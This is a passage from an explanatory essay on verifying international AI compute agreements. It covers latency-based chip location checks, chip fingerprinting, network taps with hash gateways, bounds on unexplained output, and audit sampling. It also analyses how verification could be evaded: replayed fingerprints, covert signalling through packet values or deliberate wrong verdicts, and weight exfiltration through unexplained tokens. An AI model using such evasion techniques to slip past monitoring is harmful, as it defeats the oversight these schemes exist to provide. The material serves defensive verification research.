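1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
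4. The landmark works out the greatest possible distance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and the signal had to go there and back, so

   distance ≤ (round-trip time / 2) × 200 km per ms.

A round trip of 10 ms between a landmark and the chip puts the chip within 1,000 km of that landmark. Each landmark's round-trip time gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

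An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than the distance allows. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is near, while a slow one might come from a distant chip, a busy network or an owner holding the answer back. The method works well for confirming that a chip is where it should be, but not for finding a missing one.

Suppose a buyer promises to keep its chips in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there requires an answer within 5 ms, which means a chip can be at most 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a chip smuggled there needs at least 25 ms to answer and fails the check. The failed check shows that the chip has left but not where it went.

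The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there could accept only replies that arrive in well under 2 ms. Each millisecond allowed for signing the number adds 100 km to the limit. The 1,000 km limit is also calculated for ordinary fibre. Radio waves in air travel about one and a half times as fast, so a cheat with a chain of microwave relays could stretch the limit to nearly 1,500 km.

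Location checks would cost little. IAPS estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Researchers there thought the necessary update to the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million. The method has already been demonstrated on H100 chips, with ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

A location check cannot detect that the wrong customer is using a chip remotely. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Those chips are where their owners say they are, so the US government has to deal with remote use through other rules, such as the licence requirement it introduced in November.

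### Proving that the right chip answered

A landmark also has to verify which chip replied. If an owner can copy the chip's secret key into an ordinary computer near the landmark, that computer can answer every challenge while the real chip is used in another country.

The buyer has the chip and may have months to attack it. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. They think a well-equipped laboratory could extract the keys with ion beams or laser microscopes. Nvidia's honesty would not prevent this, because the buyer has physical access to the hardware.

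Another approach is to identify a chip by small physical differences that arise in manufacturing. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that any customer renting a chip can run. It maps how long each of the chip's processing units takes to reach different parts of the memory. One chip's map hardly changed during six hours at full load. The test can also expose a cheaper type of chip sold as a better one. Nvidia's B200, for example, consists of two pieces of silicon, and a request that crosses between them takes about 11% longer.

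Alpay and Alpay first tried to check location by having a rented server time its connections to 30 landmarks. The tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik for a server that was supposed to be in Sofia.

They then reversed the direction and had a worldwide public network of measuring devices contact a server with a B200. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, they discarded one whose result was physically impossible for its recorded position. The fastest reply took 0.79 ms, which put the server within 79 km of that device. Together the measurements placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. With an older chip in an area with fewer landmarks, the equivalent distance was 270 km.

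This experiment located a server's network connection more convincingly than its chip. The public devices timed replies from an open port on the server, while the map of delays came from a separate memory test on the chip. The certificate contains hashes of both results, which stops anyone from altering them later, but it does not show that the port and the chip were in the same building. A dishonest owner could leave the server in place and forward the memory test to a chip elsewhere.

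Alpay and Alpay argue that a substitute chip would be detected because its map would be different, but an owner who has recorded the original chip's map can send that recording again. Their perfect score at telling chips apart also came from comparing two different products, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model differ.

Tee and Happel try to prevent replayed answers by using a new random number, called a seed, for each check. Before selling a chip, the seller records the chip's response to many seeds. A landmark later picks one it has not used before. On the chip, many processing units race to add 1 to a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences. The seed decides which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait, so every seed gives a different pattern.

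Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s with two seeds and ten runs for each combination. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 98.5% to 100%. At 98.5% accuracy, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 mistakes. A large fleet would also contain more chips that resemble one another, so the results from 24 chips may overstate the method's accuracy. They still need to find out whether the patterns survive ageing, transport and temperature changes.

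A bigger problem is that each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the landmark has to time the whole run along with the signal's journey. An owner who makes the chip run 1% faster, perhaps by raising its clock speed, saves 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. That is farther than from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise this danger. They also need to show that nobody can simulate a chip quickly enough to answer for it. Their test is a promising way to identify the chip that replied, but it is still much too slow to locate it.

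Physical identification could make a location check less dependent on the seller, because whoever registers a chip can recognise it later without a key from Nvidia. Inspectors from two rival states could each register the same chips on their own computers, as long as both were present and the owner let them run the test.

### What Nvidia can already track

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia was more positive in private. He told MIT Technology Review on 12 November that the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster wants the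 bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates a chip's location from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The tool is about as accurate as other internet location services, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by American export officials. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

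Foster and the association can both be right. Nvidia can locate chips for customers who cooperate, but nobody has shown that its method works against an owner with a good laboratory and a reason to cheat. The 100,000 chips are only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide.

Customers install the software themselves, so a smuggler can leave it out. Missing reports are still useful evidence if every chip is supposed to report. Suppose a dealer owns 10,000 tracked chips, of which 2% are not reporting at any time because of faults and maintenance. If the dealer smuggles out 1,000 of them, the number not reporting rises from 200 to about 1,180, which is a good reason to send an inspector. If the dealer smuggles out only 50, the number rises to about 250, which could be due to more faults or maintenance than usual.

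The company running the checks also profits from the sales. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that at the hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintains that Nvidia has complied with export controls, but a government that wants dependable warnings would be wise to run some of the landmarks itself.

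### What the buyer could get elsewhere

A buyer will accept location checks only if the chips are worth it. Let *V* be the value of the chips on offer, *B* the burden of the checks and *A* the value of the buyer's best alternative. The buyer accepts when

*V* − *B* > *A*.

Suppose the chips are worth 10 to a buyer and the location checks reduce that by 2, so the offer is worth 8. Domestic chips are worth 4, and smuggled ones are worth 7 after allowing for the risk and the higher price. The buyer accepts the offer, but would refuse if the seller also asked for concessions worth more than 1. If better tracking stops the smuggling, the best alternative falls to 4 and the seller can ask for concessions worth up to 4. Tracking can therefore increase the seller's leverage over honest buyers as well as catch dishonest ones. If domestic chips improve until they are worth 8, the seller loses this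 leverage, however well the tracking works.

Chinese demand for American chips is still strong. Reuters found $3.2 billion worth of Chinese projects that specified restricted Nvidia chips. The planners may not have obtained those chips, but the specifications suggest they wanted them. In July 2025 the Financial Times found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months.

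In February 2026, however, an American export official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China in the two months since President Trump allowed the sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The limited shipments later that year needed case-by-case approval from Beijing. Official rejection is real, but it has not removed the demand, and many buyers would probably order more Nvidia chips if both governments let them.

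They may still refuse American tracking. A company can buy smuggled chips without promising to report to anyone, so its purchase is evidence of a high *V* but gives no information about *B*. The Chinese government, which would have to approve any such bargain, may put *B* very high for chips in sensitive places. If it believes that a tracking system could help an enemy map or disable its data centres in a war, no realistic improvement in the chips would make the offer attractive.

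China's alternatives to Nvidia chips are also improving. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Serving a model to users is different from training one, so this does not show that DeepSeek could do without Nvidia entirely. Chinese factories also can't yet make enough chips to meet demand. American leverage probably remains strongest over large training runs and the total number of chips China can use, but it shrinks as Huawei's output grows.

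A seller with less leverage is less able to punish a buyer for diverting chips. The buyer is deterred when *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is what the buyer loses if caught, and *G* is what it gains by diverting. Without a kill switch, *C* is mostly the loss of future chips. Suppose the buyer values those chips at 50 and would gain 10 by diverting a large shipment. A detection chance above 20% is then enough to deter it. If domestic chips can replace four fifths of what the buyer would lose, *C* falls to 10, and even certain detection no longer deters it.

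The seller can respond by delivering in smaller lots. If it splits the shipment into ten and each lot is worth 1 to a buyer that cheats, a detection chance above 10% is again enough to deter cheating. This works only if the seller checks each lot before sending the next, which makes the buyer wait longer for its full order.

Washington can also lose its leverage by selling chips freely, because buyers then have no reason to accept conditions. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment similarly argues in Transformer that location checks make sense only while the American government cares about restricting China's access to chips. If Washington instead bans sales altogether, as the AI Overwatch Act would for the best chips, China gains nothing by cooperating. A ban may still be sensible if the government mainly wants to slow China down, but a bargain requires both a credible offer to sell and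 a credible threat to stop.

Buyers in third countries can also switch to other suppliers, and some critics of the Act fear that compulsory tracking will push them towards Huawei. In 2025 Huawei's chips were too scarce and too weak to be a serious option for most of these buyers, but that could change during a long agreement.

### Trading chips for safety commitments

Some proposals would require buyers to do more than report their chips' location truthfully. Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits of safe AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to keep outsiders from undercutting those rules. States that wanted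 the benefits would have a reason to adopt the safety rules.

The proposal dates from a time when China had fewer alternatives to American chips. It may still suit countries that have none, such as the Gulf states. A similar offer to China would meet suspicion in Beijing and opposition in Washington, even from people who support talks, such as Sheehan.

The seller could not use location checks to find out whether a buyer was keeping a safety commitment. A chip at the right address in Abu Dhabi can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and its replies to a landmark server look the same in both cases. The seller could make future deliveries depend on the buyer keeping its commitment, but it would need other evidence to judge whether the buyer had done so.

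Location checks are better suited to a narrower commitment, in which a buyer promises to keep all its imported chips at a few declared sites where inspectors can count them. Regular checks would give early warning when chips left a site for another region, so inspectors could visit less often. The checks would miss a move across town, since even the best result above was accurate only to within 44 km. The system would also not cover chips that the buyer made itself.

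### Why the seller stays unchecked

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit their training runs, and American location checks were the only means of verification. The United States would learn something about Nvidia chips in China, but the checks would not help China detect an American violation because it would learn nothing about chips in the United States. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, and Nvidia requires Fleet Intelligence only of providers outside the United States.

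Extending the same tracking to American data centres would not fix this. Nvidia would still make the keys and run the landmarks, and the American government could order it to report whatever the government wanted. China could place its own landmarks near American sites, but they would still time signatures from chips made by Nvidia, which answers to the American government and may have kept copies of the keys.

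China could avoid the keys by registering American chips physically, as Tee and Happel propose. Its inspectors would have to enter American data centres and run Chinese code on the chips, and that code would worry Washington for the same reasons the H20 worried Beijing. China would also need something to offer in return. The seller has leverage because China wants its chips, but Beijing has no such leverage over a country that does not need to buy chips from China.

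## Network taps that both sides can check

Two rivals can monitor each other on equal terms (trust level 3) if each may install its own device in the other's data centres and each can verify that the foreign device does only its job. A *network tap*, which copies the traffic on a data link for recording or fingerprinting, is well suited to this arrangement. It sits on the cables instead of inside the AI chips, so engineers can add it to an existing data centre whether Nvidia or Huawei made the chips.

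Baker and colleagues include network taps among their six layers of checks. The most detailed design is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It sits at the data centre's boundary and fingerprints all traffic between the AI chips and the outside world. The verifier receives the fingerprints but not the traffic itself. A state could still run forbidden work inside, but it could not send out the results without leaving a record that it might later have to explain.

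### One request and its answer

Suppose a customer asks an AI model in a monitored data centre to translate a contract.

1. The request arrives encrypted, as most internet traffic does. A server belonging to the prover, just inside the building, removes the encryption.
2. The readable request passes through the Secure Gateway Device, which is the only route to the AI chips. The device computes a hash of its contents and forwards it.
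3. A server runs the model, which produces the translation one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.
4. The translation goes back through the device, which hashes it too. The prover's server encrypts it and sends it to the customer.
5. The hashes travel to the verifier along a separate optical fibre. Both sides store them and note when they arrived. The prover also stores the request and the translation for as long as the agreement requires.

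The device hashes packets, the small units into which networks divide data, in groups of a fixed size. It cannot detect where one customer's answer ends and the next begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a group is 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If the model sends one answer of 120 tokens and then another of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens and whatever follows.

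The prover therefore keeps an index of which requests and answers belong to each hash. If the verifier later challenges the first hash, the prover must produce the contents of exactly those 150 packets. Small groups create a huge number of hashes to store, while very large groups make each challenge take a lot of computation, because someone has to rerun all the work in the group.

Groups also must not be too small because the verifier could guess what they contain. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look up the answer. A machine as fast as a specialised Bitcoin miner can compute about 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, that is enough to try every plausible sequence of

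log(5.2 × 10^20) / log(1,000) ≈ 6.9 tokens.

A group of 100 packets puts such guessing far out of reach.

Some data centres keep traffic encrypted all the way to the AI servers. The device can then hash the encrypted traffic, and the prover stores the keys with its records. This fails if the keys never leave a protected area of the chip that even the data centre's owner cannot read, so the agreement might have to forbid this.

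### Why the prover can tolerate a foreign processor

The verifier has to rely on the processor that computes the hashes, so it will want to supply that processor. The prover's traffic would then be read in plain text by a rival country's chip, but the prover could check that chip's output more easily than an H20's. The hash processor has one outgoing fibre and only one correct message to send on it, while an H20 is connected to the rest of a server and its network, and its owner cannot easily tell what all its signals mean.

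Each group of packets has exactly one correct hash. The prover has its own copy of the packets, so it can compute the hash on its own processor and compare it with the verifier's. If the verifier's processor added a customer's name, or changed a single bit, the hashes would not match.

To make the comparison, the prover has to see exactly what the verifier receives. It uses a *passive splitter*, a piece of glass that divides the light in one fibre between two. One branch carries the hashes towards the verifier, and the other carries a copy to the prover. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, so the prover can watch the link but cannot send anything into it.

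The prover also receives the hashes on its own equipment and retransmits them, so that only the bits themselves reach the verifier. Because the prover could alter the hashes in this step, the verifier puts another splitter after the prover's equipment, and the verifier's processor compares the hashes it sent with those that came out. This way, each side checks the other using only its own processors.

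The prover could not hide a forbidden job by switching the processor off, because the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. The verifier could not use a compromised processor to steal secrets unless it found another way to get them out of the building. The prover would probably want to destroy the processor when it wore out, in case its memory held something valuable.

The H20 dispute was also about remote shutdown, which a device on the only route into a data centre could cause. The parties could reduce this risk by having the prover build the part that the traffic passes through. A splitter would send a copy of the traffic to the verifier's hash processor, so customers would still get their answers if the processor failed.

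### Why glass is easier to inspect than silicon

The simplest kind of splitter is two glass fibres melted together so that light from one spreads into both. It has no power supply, memory or program. Cankaya describes it as "glass touching glass" and thinks that inspectors can check it with a microscope. They only have to confirm that it contains no electronics.

The parties can check whether a splitter is safe by taking it apart, whereas a dopant attack on a processor may go undetected even then. A splitter's parts are also simple enough to replace. If a thorough inspection would destroy a splitter, the parties can keep spares so that they can remove one at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

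Reading the light from a splitter still requires a processor. A receiver has to turn flashes of light into bits, and on fast links it does this with a complex signal-processing chip. Each side needs receivers that it trusts, but the other side does not have to trust them. Cankaya warns that securing the supply of such chips takes years and expensive infrastructure, even for a national security agency that needs to convince only itself.

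The hashing can run on a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the owner sets up after it leaves the factory, so a saboteur at the factory cannot know which part of the chip will do what. The German company Infodas uses this approach in a network card approved for German, EU and NATO networks that carry secret information.

### Random numbers that neither side controls

Every packet carries some routine values that the sender may choose, such as a starting number for a new connection. Either side could try to hide signals in these values, so a part of the gateway called the *active warden* replaces them with new ones. Neither government can be allowed to pick the new values, and they must be unpredictable because hackers can hijack a connection if they can guess its numbers.

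The two sides produce them with a *coin-flip protocol*. Here is a version with single digits.

1. The prover secretly picks 7 and the verifier secretly picks 5. Each sends the other a hash commitment to its digit, with random data added to prevent guessing.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its digit and its random data.
3. Each side checks that what the other revealed matches the hash.
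4. They add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. Here 7 + 5 = 12, so the result is 2.

The result is random if either side is honest. Suppose the prover always picks 7 and the verifier picks at random. The verifier's ten possible digits, 0 to 9, lead to the results 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each appears once, so all ten are equally likely. The same is true if the verifier cheats instead.

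Without the commitments, the side that went second could see the first digit and choose its own to get any result it liked. Even with them, the side that reveals last knows the result before the other side does and can refuse to continue if it dislikes it. The other side sees every refusal, so the agreement can treat repeated refusals as a violation.

The real device uses bits instead of digits and combines them with XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The two sides prepare large batches of bits in advance and use them in strict order, so customers do not have to wait for a coin flip. Both sides can check that the warden used the right bits by watching its output through splitters.

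### What each side still has to believe

The design removes the shared processor but still depends on several assumptions.

- **The premises are guarded.** Someone has to watch who enters, what they touch, the cables to the taps and the outer perimeter. Cankaya wants this monitoring to be continuous, with random inspections of the splitters, sensors and seals.
- **There are no unmonitored links.** A second cable, a hidden transmitter or a disk in somebody's pocket would bypass the gateway.
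- **The hash functions are sound.** If one government had secretly found a way to make two different records with the same hash, it could replace an illegal record with a legal one.
- **Each side's own equipment works.** If the prover has compromised the verifier's processor, or the verifier has compromised the one the prover uses to check it, the comparison means little.

The parties can strengthen the third assumption with little extra effort by hashing everything twice, once with an American standard and once with a Chinese one, so that a forger would have to break both.

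The first two are much harder because they bring back the human inspection that the halt treaty relied on. Guards from a rival state, or guards both states accept, would have to stay at the data centre for as long as the agreement lasted. Perfect isolation is also unrealistic. Cankaya thinks keeping leakage around the taps below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating it. At one kilobit per second, copying a large model of one terabyte would take about 250 years.

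If the two processors disagree, the parties again have to tell cheating from malfunction. Cankaya lists how to raise the alarm securely in such a case as one of the problems that still need work.

### How much may leave unexplained

A verifier with a complete set of hashes still needs to know whether the declared work accounts for all the information that left the prover's computers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also from ICML 2026, describes a way to measure and limit the amount left unexplained. All traffic to and from the prover's computers passes through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation, given the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

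Information theory provides a natural way to measure how much remains unexplained. If the permitted computation gives a token the probability *p*, the unexplained information in that token is

−log₂(*p*) bits.

If the computation predicts a token with certainty, the token carries zero unexplained bits. If it considers two tokens equally likely, either one carries 1 bit. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 151,936 carries about 17 bits. A prover that wants to send out the results of undeclared work has to fit them into these unexplained bits, so better predictions reduce how much it can send.

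The prediction requires running the model again, which exposes the prover's secrets to whoever controls the computer. The proposal offers three ways to protect them. The prover can repeat the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can repeat it inside an enclosure that the prover controls. Alternatively, the prover can provide a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that the prover did the calculation correctly, which reveals nothing else about it. The proposal describes an architecture and outlines a plan for a prototype.

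In related work, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information an attacker who controls an AI server could get past such a check. For one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut this to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, or about 0.1 bits per token, while wrongly flagging honest output at a rate of 1 in 10,000. That limit would slow a theft of the model by a factor of more than 200.

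That is a large improvement, but a large data centre produces a lot of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. The unexplained total could reach

0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the prover controls every answer. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, gives a rough estimate of only about 100 bits per second through boundary taps. The two figures differ by a factor of 400,000. Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in judging whether boundary taps are enough on their own.

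Much of the remainder exists because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so a second run may not match the first exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that the outputs can match bit for bit if the prover records the relevant conditions, such as the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. DeepSeek has released software that makes the results of a large commercial model repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. If these methods work across a whole data centre, the unexplained part of the model's answers should shrink towards zero.

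Other traffic, such as engineers' logins, software updates and fault reports, may be harder to explain because running a model again will not reproduce it. Nobody has published a good account of how much of the traffic at a real AI data centre is like this. The agreement would need to limit how much of this traffic may leave the data centre.

### What taps would cost

Boundary taps are cheap because an AI data centre sends out much less data than its chips exchange with one another. Cankaya takes a standard unit of 256 Nvidia chips that produces 385,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves with a lot of packaging, about 250 bytes in total, so the unit sends out

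385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second,

or 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). An ordinary network card can handle ten times as much. A data centre with 200,000 chips has almost 800 such units and sends out about 600 Gb/s.

Cankaya then allows for 100 times more traffic, in case the estimate is incomplete. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. That is about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on Colossus 1, its data centre in Memphis. This excludes guards, inspections and secure enclosures, which would probably cost far more than the taps.

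Taps can also go on the links inside a data centre, where they see more but cost more.

| Where the taps go | What they can see | Estimated upfront cost, as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Requests, answers, commands and files | Less than 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Training data and saved models | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between AI chips | Samples of the calculations in progress | 0.2–1.5% |

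Storing the records of text traffic is affordable too. For 100,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. That would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes, costing about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices. The verifier would need 200 petabytes a year to store a separate hash for every packet, but only 1.3 petabytes to store one hash for every 150 packets.

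These storage figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that the prover keeps the packaging around every token and compresses nothing. A site that generated video would need a separate estimate. Keeping a year of customers' conversations also gives thieves an attractive target and may conflict with privacy laws.

### What engineers have built so far

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. The smallest useful demonstration would need one AI server, one gateway and one server to check the records. A larger site would use many gateways in parallel, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

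Most of the ingredients exist, but the complete device does not.

| Component | Progress |
|---|---|
| Passive splitters | Widely available |
| Taps that copy and time-stamp traffic | In commercial use at 10 to 400 Gb/s |
| Fast hashing on an FPGA | Demonstrated in research |
| Active warden at 100 Gb/s | Built from a programmable switch, for use by one trusted owner |
| Active warden in fixed FPGA circuits | Not built |
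| Complete gateway for two rivals | Design only, with a software simulation at 39 megabits per second |

The German stock exchange in Frankfurt shows that taps can work at scale. It uses 60 FPGA-based devices to capture and time-stamp trading traffic, partly because European financial rules require reliable records. Some traders have a strong motive to hide what they do, as a cheating state would. But the exchange owns its building and its taps, and no trader can send an intelligence service to tamper with them.

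Reliability also matters, because a fault in the gateway could cut the AI chips off from their customers. At $2 per million tokens, the 256-chip unit described above earns about $67,000 a day, so operators would want spare gateways ready to take over.

Retrofitting should be fairly easy at the boundary, where a delay of about ten milliseconds makes little difference to someone waiting for an answer. It is harder inside, because splitting a beam leaves each branch with less light, and engineers do not yet know whether the fastest internal links can tolerate the loss. Chips in the same rack also often communicate over copper wires, which a passive splitter cannot tap. Monitoring those wires would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects that production could not begin for at least a year.

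### Work that stays inside the building

A boundary tap captures results leaving a data centre but does not observe the computation inside. A state could therefore secretly train a forbidden model in a monitored data centre and keep it there. If the state used the model to answer customers, the answers would not match those of any declared model, and a check might expose the forbidden one. But the state could instead wait until training was finished, expel the guards and take the model. As with the halt treaty, the agreement would then provide some warning but would not prevent the breakout.

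Internal taps would help, although they can miss traffic. Some of Google's clusters connect more than 9,000 AI chips, so if taps were only on the links between clusters, an entire frontier training run could finish without its traffic passing through one. Cankaya also suggests filling the computers' memory with random data from time to time, which would erase a hidden model. This might take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for built-in drives.

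Limiting how fast groups of chips can communicate is a simpler way to hinder training, and the halt treaty might also use it. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips showing that such limits affect training and ordinary use differently. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits the connections of small groups of chips. The method needs much less equipment than recording every packet, but it provides no evidence of what a permitted model is doing.

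*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, another ICML 2026 proposal, distinguishes training from answering questions by whether the work can be split into small, separate jobs. A data centre can answer each question separately, using only a fixed model, the question and a modest amount of computation. A training step depends on the changes made by all the earlier steps, which can amount to terabytes for a large model. The proposal includes protocols for checking, without revealing confidential information, that a data centre's work consists of small, separate jobs. This could rule out frontier training while leaving the prover free to run its models.

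Limits on unexplained information work best against forbidden work that produces a large output. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take centuries to transmit, but a page of text would take about 16 seconds. Even a tiny leak could therefore matter if it contained advice on making a weapon. But if a permitted model gave that advice through the normal route, the gateway would have recorded both the question and the answer.

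The gateway's records cover only the data centres where the parties install it, so finding undeclared sites still depends on satellites and informants. Even at a declared site, a hash does not show whether the translated document was a contract or instructions for making a pathogen. Someone has to open a sample of the records and rerun the work, and the two governments still have to agree on whose computers to use.

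## Examining the records: separate computers or one shared data centre

With network taps, the verifier stores hashes and the prover keeps the records they were computed from. Finding out whether the prover followed the rules requires examining a sample of those records. They contain customers' conversations, and checking them also requires the model that produced the answers. The prover will agree only if the check outputs a verdict and nothing else.

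Cankaya proposes that computers belonging to different parties read the same records side by side, which stays at trust level 3. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) proposes that the parties build one data centre they all trust, which is level 4.

### Three computers and one verdict

Cankaya's *auditing environment* is a guarded room inside the prover's data centre, with no connection to the prover's other computers. It could be as small as three server racks. It contains at least three computers, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different suppliers and little software in common, because a flaw shared by all of them would defeat the comparison.

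1. The verifier chooses a hash at random and sends it into the room over a one-way optical link.
2. The prover supplies the record behind that hash, together with the settings needed to repeat the work. Splitters deliver identical copies to all the computers.
3. Each computer hashes the record. If the record is missing or does not match the chosen hash, the prover has failed the check.
4. Each computer runs the declared model on the recorded request and compares the answer with the recorded one.
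5. Each computer applies the rules of the agreement. It might check that the job was not training, that the model is on an approved list and that the use is not forbidden.
6. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves on a fibre that both governments monitor.

If there is no problem, the verdict can be just the chosen hash. If there is a problem, the verdict can point to the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

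If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the parties investigate. With only two computers, a disagreement would not show which one was wrong. Adding a third suggests where to look first, though the computer that disagrees with the other two could still be the only one working correctly if they share a flaw.

A disagreement can itself leak information, because the verifier's computer has seen the prover's secrets and could give a wrong verdict on purpose as a signal. If a wrong verdict means 1 and a normal one means 0, the computer could send out a 256-bit encryption key in 256 checks, with about 128 wrong verdicts. Cleverer codes would need fewer wrong verdicts. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on a maximum fault rate and to investigate the machine if it exceeds that rate.

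Cankaya tolerates a slow leak of information around the taps, but almost any leak from the auditing environment is too much, because the verifier's machine works directly on the secrets there and could pick out the few most valuable bits. However, the auditing environment is small enough to guard far more strictly than a whole data centre.

### A fast computer that nobody has to trust

Running a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to secure fully. Cankaya therefore divides each party's computer into a small, simple *instructor* that the party trusts and a fast, untrusted *executor* that the instructor manages. The executor might contain ordinary Nvidia chips, even when China is the party relying on the result.

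Suppose a record shows that a model answered a question with "Paris". The instructor sends the executor the model and the question but not the recorded answer. The executor returns its own answer, and the instructor compares the two. If a sabotaged executor had the recorded answer, it could repeat it and make a false record pass. Without it, the executor generally has to do the calculation to get a match. It can still cause false alarms by returning wrong answers, but it can't easily hide a violation.

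Even if the answer is withheld from the executors, the prover could still cheat because it also supplies the question. It could hide a coded copy of a false answer in the question for a sabotaged executor to find. To succeed, the prover would need to have sabotaged the executors of both the verifier and the third party, which is much harder if their chips come from different makers.

### How many records to check

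Checking every record would mean repeating all of the prover's work, so the verifier checks a random sample. The calculation is the one used earlier for dummy chips at a declared site. If a fraction *p* of the records break the rules, the chance that *n* checks catch at least one violation is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of the records break the rules, checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If 0.1% break the rules, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* checks, where *p* is the fraction of records that break the rules.

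| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula does not include the size of the data centre. If one record in a thousand breaks the rules, a record drawn at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a violation, whether there are a million records or a trillion. For the same reason, opinion pollsters question about as many people in a small country as in a large one.

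More violations can go undetected at a larger site, even if the percentage is the same. Cankaya's reference data centre has 200,000 chips and answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% of its work is 17 million requests. If a state made only 1,000 forbidden requests in a day, the verifier would have to check about 51 million records to have a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore a good defence against a large secret project, such as thousands of AI agents doing banned research, but a poor one against a single dangerous conversation.

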